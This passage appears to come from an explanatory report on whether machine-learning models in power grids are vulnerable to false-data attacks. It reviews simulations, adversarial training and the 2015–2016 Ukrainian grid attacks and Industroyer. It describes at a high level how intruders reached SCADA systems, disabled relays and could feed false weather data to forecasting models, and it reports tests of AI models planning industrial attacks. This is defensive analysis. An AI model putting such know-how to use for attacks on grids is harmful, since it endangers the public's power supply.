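One possible defence is adversarial training, in which a model is exposed to attacks while it learns. Pan and colleagues continued training one of the winning controllers while their simulated attacker disconnected lines. Training had been difficult when they started with an untrained controller. They report that the retrained controller did significantly better against several attackers, and also when there was no attack. Practice with disconnected lines may have made it a better controller in general.

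Adversarial training seems to make forecasting models more robust but less accurate, as it did in earlier studies of solar and wind forecasts that Kortmann and Cramer describe. An operator would need extra fuel or reserves every day to make up for the lost accuracy, even though the attack might never happen. Training against one type of attack may also leave a model unprepared for others, as happened with the detector trained on the 2009 type of false data.

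Another option is to leave the model unchanged and look for signs of altered inputs. Afrin proposes measuring how much each input contributes to the estimate, because false data can make these contributions unusually uneven. In Afrin's simulations, this method detected several types of attack with high accuracy.

### What the simulations leave out

The attackers in these experiments have very different kinds of access. In the Swiss study, the attacker can change weather data on its way to the operator and, in one version, send test inputs to the forecasting model. Chen and colleagues point out that some companies sell forecasting as an online service, which could make such testing possible. Testing would be harder if the operator ran the model on its own protected computers. Afrin's attacker can rewrite every measurement, which would probably take a dishonest employee or a break-in at the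 utility's data centre.

The simulations also leave out operators' judgement. Chen and colleagues thought the altered Swiss temperatures looked similar enough to the originals to pass inspection, but they did not ask any operators to inspect them. An experienced operator might question a forecast 10% lower than on a similar day last week, or check the temperatures against a second weather service. A backup forecast that didn't rely on the same temperatures could also help.

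Most of the simulations also leave out protective relays. A relay can save an overloaded line from damage by disconnecting it, but the power then moves to other lines and may overload them. Leaving relays out could therefore make the simulated harm too large or too small.

Load shedding occurred on 27 to 31% of days in a simulation in which the attacker had access every day, nobody noticed, and nobody corrected the schedule, so the figure is not an estimate of how often attackers would succeed. None of the experiments measures how likely those conditions are. To argue that they are possible, Afrin cites the 2015 intrusion into Ukrainian power companies.

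## The Ukraine attacks and Industroyer as precedents

Cyberattacks cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016. Researchers who study attacks on learned models often cite these events as evidence that intruders do get into grid computers. According to published investigations, however, the intruders switched equipment off and did not try to mislead a model. The relevance of the attacks to machine learning depends on which systems the intruders reached and what else they could have done from there.

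### The 2015 power cuts

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian regional distribution companies within about half an hour of each other. They disconnected at least 27 substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power for between one and six hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, which shares security information among North American electricity companies, and SANS, which trains security staff, calls these the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power outages. The report rates the effect on Ukraine's power system as low. At most 73 megawatt-hours of electricity went undelivered, about 0.015% of the country's daily consumption.

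The intruders had broken in more than six months earlier. They entered the companies' office networks through emails with infected attachments, stole staff passwords and used them to reach the SCADA systems. The three companies used different control software, so the intruders had to learn all three systems. On the day of the attack, they opened the breakers by sending ordinary commands through the companies' own software, and they locked the operators out of their workstations. Malware helped the intruders get in and slowed the recovery by wiping computers, but E-ISAC and SANS stress that it did not cause the outages.

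The intruders also disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not close the breakers remotely. The companies restored power by operating the equipment manually. According to *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a 2017 report by the industrial security company Dragos, some places went without automated control for a year or more.

The evidence is good but incomplete. A US government team visited Ukraine and based its account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, on interviews at six organisations, but could not independently review the technical evidence. E-ISAC and SANS considered the attack confirmed, partly because malware samples and some SCADA logs were available, but they lacked recordings of network traffic from the attack and logs from field equipment. Investigators could therefore have missed falsified measurements, although they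 reported no sign of any. In 2021, the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

### The 2016 power cut and Industroyer

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, another attack shut down a transmission substation outside Kyiv. The outage cut the city's electricity consumption at that hour by about a fifth, and power returned a little over an hour later. The Slovak antivirus company ESET, in *Industroyer* (2017), identified new malware as the most likely cause. Dragos, which calls the malware CRASHOVERRIDE, examined parts of it and concluded with high confidence that the attackers had used it in Kyiv.

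In the 2015 attack, people sent the commands that opened the breakers, but Industroyer could send them itself, using the standard protocols that control rooms use to communicate with substations. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) notes that no earlier grid attack had used malware to produce the physical effect semi-autonomously. Because Industroyer mostly used legitimate commands, a software patch would not have stopped it. It still depended on the attackers' knowledge of the substation. The module that Dragos studied most closely could not find its own targets, so the attackers had to supply a list of devices in advance.

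Experts have disagreed about how much damage the malware could do. In June 2017, Dragos expected that an attack on several sites at once would cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days, but not weeks. ESET thought the possible effects ranged from a simple power cut to cascading failures and damaged equipment.

In 2019, Dragos researcher Joe Slowik concluded that the attackers had wanted to cause lasting damage. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* explains that they had tried to disable the substation's protective relays. Slowik believes they opened the breakers as a first step and expected the operators to restore power without this protection, so that a surge could damage equipment and prolong the outage for months. Dragos has adopted this interpretation.

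The attempt to disable the relays failed because the attackers' code contained errors. The attackers also tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but reached fewer than they intended. Slowik acknowledges that other safeguards might have prevented the damage even if the code had worked. He infers the attackers' aim from the order of their actions, so his account of it is less certain than the account of the outage.

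### Later incidents

In April 2022, attackers prepared a new version of the malware to use against a regional Ukrainian energy provider. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US programme on the security of industrial equipment, lists eight high-voltage substations as the targets. The attackers had scheduled the malware to run on 8 April, but defenders found it first and it had no effect, according to MITRE's *Industroyer2* (2023). ESET's *Industroyer2* (2022) attributes the attempt with high confidence to Sandworm, a Russian hacking group that investigators also link to the two earlier attacks.

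Attackers have since targeted energy sites outside Ukraine, including some in Poland in December 2025. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers broke into a British power plant and prompted a four-day shutdown. The wider power supply was unaffected. As of August 2026, the type of plant and the devices involved were not publicly known.

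Many intrusions never cause an outage. In the Dragonfly spying campaign, hackers targeted an estimated 2,000 or more industrial sites, many in the electricity sector, and used malware to map the equipment there. Dragos found no physical disruption, but says the stolen information is the kind an attacker would want for planning a later attack. The 2015 intruders also entered three other Ukrainian organisations without affecting their operations.

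AI is making intrusion easier. In August 2026, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device common in critical infrastructure, in a series of attacks on water systems. Experts told Sabin (2026) that AI reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs but does not fundamentally change how attackers get in. Sabin's article, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, also reports a test by Frenos, a security vendor, of how well ten unnamed AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Three of them produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts, while the best US model with freely downloadable parameters succeeded in 5.2%. The test measured only planning, and Frenos gave the models information about their targets. Better planning would help attackers who want to open breakers as well as those who want to falsify data.

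### From intrusion to false data

Zhang and colleagues use these precedents to argue that machine learning puts power grids at risk. They write that because intruders have entered grid networks, "the input of ML cannot be assumed intact anymore", and small changes to the input can make a trained model give a badly wrong output. They also cite an attack in Iran, presumably Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged centrifuges at a nuclear site and did not involve a power grid.

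The Ukrainian attacks leave little doubt that intruders can enter grid networks, but they don't show that intruders can reach the data a learned model uses. The 2015 intruders were inside distribution companies, and the 2016 malware affected one transmission substation. The learned models in regular use are mostly for forecasting, which operators such as ERCOT do with different data and computers from the kinds involved in the attacks. The 2015 break-ins are more relevant to learned state estimators, which would use live measurements from distribution networks, but such estimators are still mainly a research topic.

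An attacker who can send commands cannot necessarily falsify measurements. Industroyer posed as the control room when it communicated with substation equipment. To falsify readings, an attacker would have to pose as the equipment or alter the data after they arrived.

One module of Industroyer is the nearest thing to false data injection in these accounts, though it is much cruder than the calculated changes that researchers simulate. Dragos had no copy of the module, but concluded from ESET's analysis that it could make operators' screens show open breakers as closed. Software that relied on the breaker positions could have acted on the same false information. Dragos describes this as a way to confuse operators during a direct attack and does not report that it happened in Kyiv.

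The incidents make some of the researchers' assumptions more plausible. In the 2010 test on real control room software, hiding a 150 MW error required changes to readings from five substations, and Industroyer2 was aimed at eight substations. An attacker also needs to know a lot about the network, and intruders who spend six months inside a company, as they did in 2015, have time to learn it.

The evidence that trained models are sensitive to false inputs comes from simulations, not from these attacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that sensitivity alone isn't enough for an attack to succeed, because false grid data must also get past the operator's automatic checks, whereas an altered photograph only has to look normal to a person. Altered measurements also threaten conventional software, so the precedents would be just as good a reason to protect grid data if no grid used machine learning.

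### Why intruders may prefer direct commands

The main objection to the argument from precedent is that an intruder who can open breakers does not need to fool a forecast, and the Ukrainian attacks support this objection. Opening a breaker can cut off customers immediately, at a time the intruder chooses. A false forecast causes a shortage only if reserves are too small and nobody corrects the schedule in time, and even then the operator decides which customers to disconnect.

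Simple methods also worked better in Ukraine than complicated ones. E-ISAC and SANS saw no sign that the 2015 intruders had used code to exploit software flaws. The intruders relied on functions the companies' systems already had. The 2016 attackers used much more specialised software, but SecurityWeek notes that they caused less disruption, and the most ambitious part of their attack failed. Misleading a learned model would be more complicated still, because the attacker would have to predict both the model's output and what the operators would do with it.

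The objection is convincing when the intruder already controls breakers and wants an immediate blackout. An intruder who wants to stay hidden might prefer to corrupt a forecast, since a blackout prompts an investigation, while a bad forecast could pass for an ordinary mistake and let the attacker try again the next week. A successful attack of this kind might never appear in an incident report, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, though it gives no reason to think that such attacks have happened.

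### Data from outside suppliers

A stronger reply is that an attacker may be able to reach a model's data but not any breakers. Zhang and colleagues note that grid software takes in weather forecasts and other data from external systems. Operators may also get solar output figures from the inverter makers' online platforms. Someone who broke into one of these suppliers could alter the data without entering the control network.

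The usual protections would do little to stop an attack that feeds false weather data to a forecasting model. CISA advises operators to isolate control networks from the internet and to use one-way links where possible. But the model needs weather data from outside, and a secure link can still carry false temperatures.

None of the attacks described above is known to have worked this way, so the precedents don't directly support this reply. The evidence for it comes from simulations such as the Swiss study, where false temperatures led to load shedding in a simplified grid. Conventional forecasts have the same weakness, so machine learning makes it worse only if operators add new outside data for their models, or if a learned model reacts more strongly to the same false temperatures than a conventional one does.

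Zhang and colleagues also cite an estimate that the European grid could lose synchronisation if malware changed the power consumption of more than 2.5 million infected devices. Such an attack would also bypass the control network, but it would change real demand instead of misleading a model about it, so attackers outside that network have alternatives to false data too.

### Manual restoration and automation

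Automation helped the 2015 intruders and made the recovery harder. E-ISAC and SANS thought the three companies were attractive targets because operators could open breakers remotely at many of their substations. When the companies lost remote control, they could still restore power because their staff knew how to run the network by hand.

The same attack could cause a longer outage in a grid with fewer field crews, or with staff who were out of practice. This is a risk of automation in general. The Ukrainian companies were vulnerable because they used remote control, which doesn't require machine learning. A company could also use machine learning for forecasting without giving up any manual switches.

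The lesson for machine learning is to keep a fallback that doesn't depend on the model. An operator could replace a suspect demand forecast with one based on a similar day the week before. A learned voltage controller would need a conventional controller as a backup, or people who could take over. Manual takeover would be harder in a grid that relied on software to coordinate thousands of batteries and solar inverters, because crews can't adjust them all by hand.

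Dragos recommends exercises in which staff run substations manually while they rebuild the SCADA system. CISA goes further and says emergency plans should assume that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". CISA was writing about the 2015 attack, but such a plan would also cover a learned controller misled by false data. E-ISAC and SANS suggested limiting which breakers each workstation can operate, so that an intruder who takes over one workstation can't shut down the whole network. Operators could restrict a learned controller in the same way.

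Analysts disagree about how far the lessons of the 2015 attack apply outside Ukraine. Some see Ukraine as a special case because of its ageing equipment, the war, and Russian attackers' familiarity with a grid built in Soviet times. E-ISAC and SANS found nothing about the attack inherently specific to Ukraine, though they accepted that the effects might differ in other countries. Dragos thought the 2016 malware could be reused immediately in Europe and parts of Asia and the Middle East. To use it in North America, attackers would first have to add support for the protocol commonly used there.

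### Where researchers and officials stand

Researchers and officials mostly treat attacks on AI as a risk to prepare for, although there is no known case in a power grid. Saman Zonouz, a Georgia Tech researcher who calls AI "both a shield and a target", says attackers can target the software that AI depends on as well as its data. Several studies by his laboratory have shown that false data can trick AI systems. "The right frame is resilience," he told Georgia Tech, meaning that the goal should be a grid that keeps operating safely when an AI system fails or is compromised, rather than a model that never fails.

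A fallback avoids some of the dispute over precedents because it is useful whether the model fails because of an intruder, a broken sensor or weather unlike any in its training data. Making a model resistant to one kind of false data is worthwhile only if someone is likely to try that attack.

The US-led guidance of December 2025 similarly advises operators to limit AI's active control when no human is in the loop. The US Department of Energy is both promoting AI in grid operation and preparing for attacks on it. It also funds much of the research in Zonouz's laboratory.

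The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, scheduled a public workshop on AI in the electricity system for 26 October 2026. Zonouz helped plan it and was due to lead its session on cybersecurity and resilience. The programme also covered how people and AI can work together and the difficulties of adding AI to existing power systems.

Security companies that investigate real intrusions emphasize people more. Dragos argued in 2017 that isolated networks, one-way firewalls and antivirus software were not adequate defenses against Industroyer, and that utilities needed staff who actively looked for intruders. The company recommended watching for unusual use of the protocols that control substations. Such monitoring could reveal malware that sends commands to breakers, but it would not catch false weather data that arrived through a supplier's normal connection.
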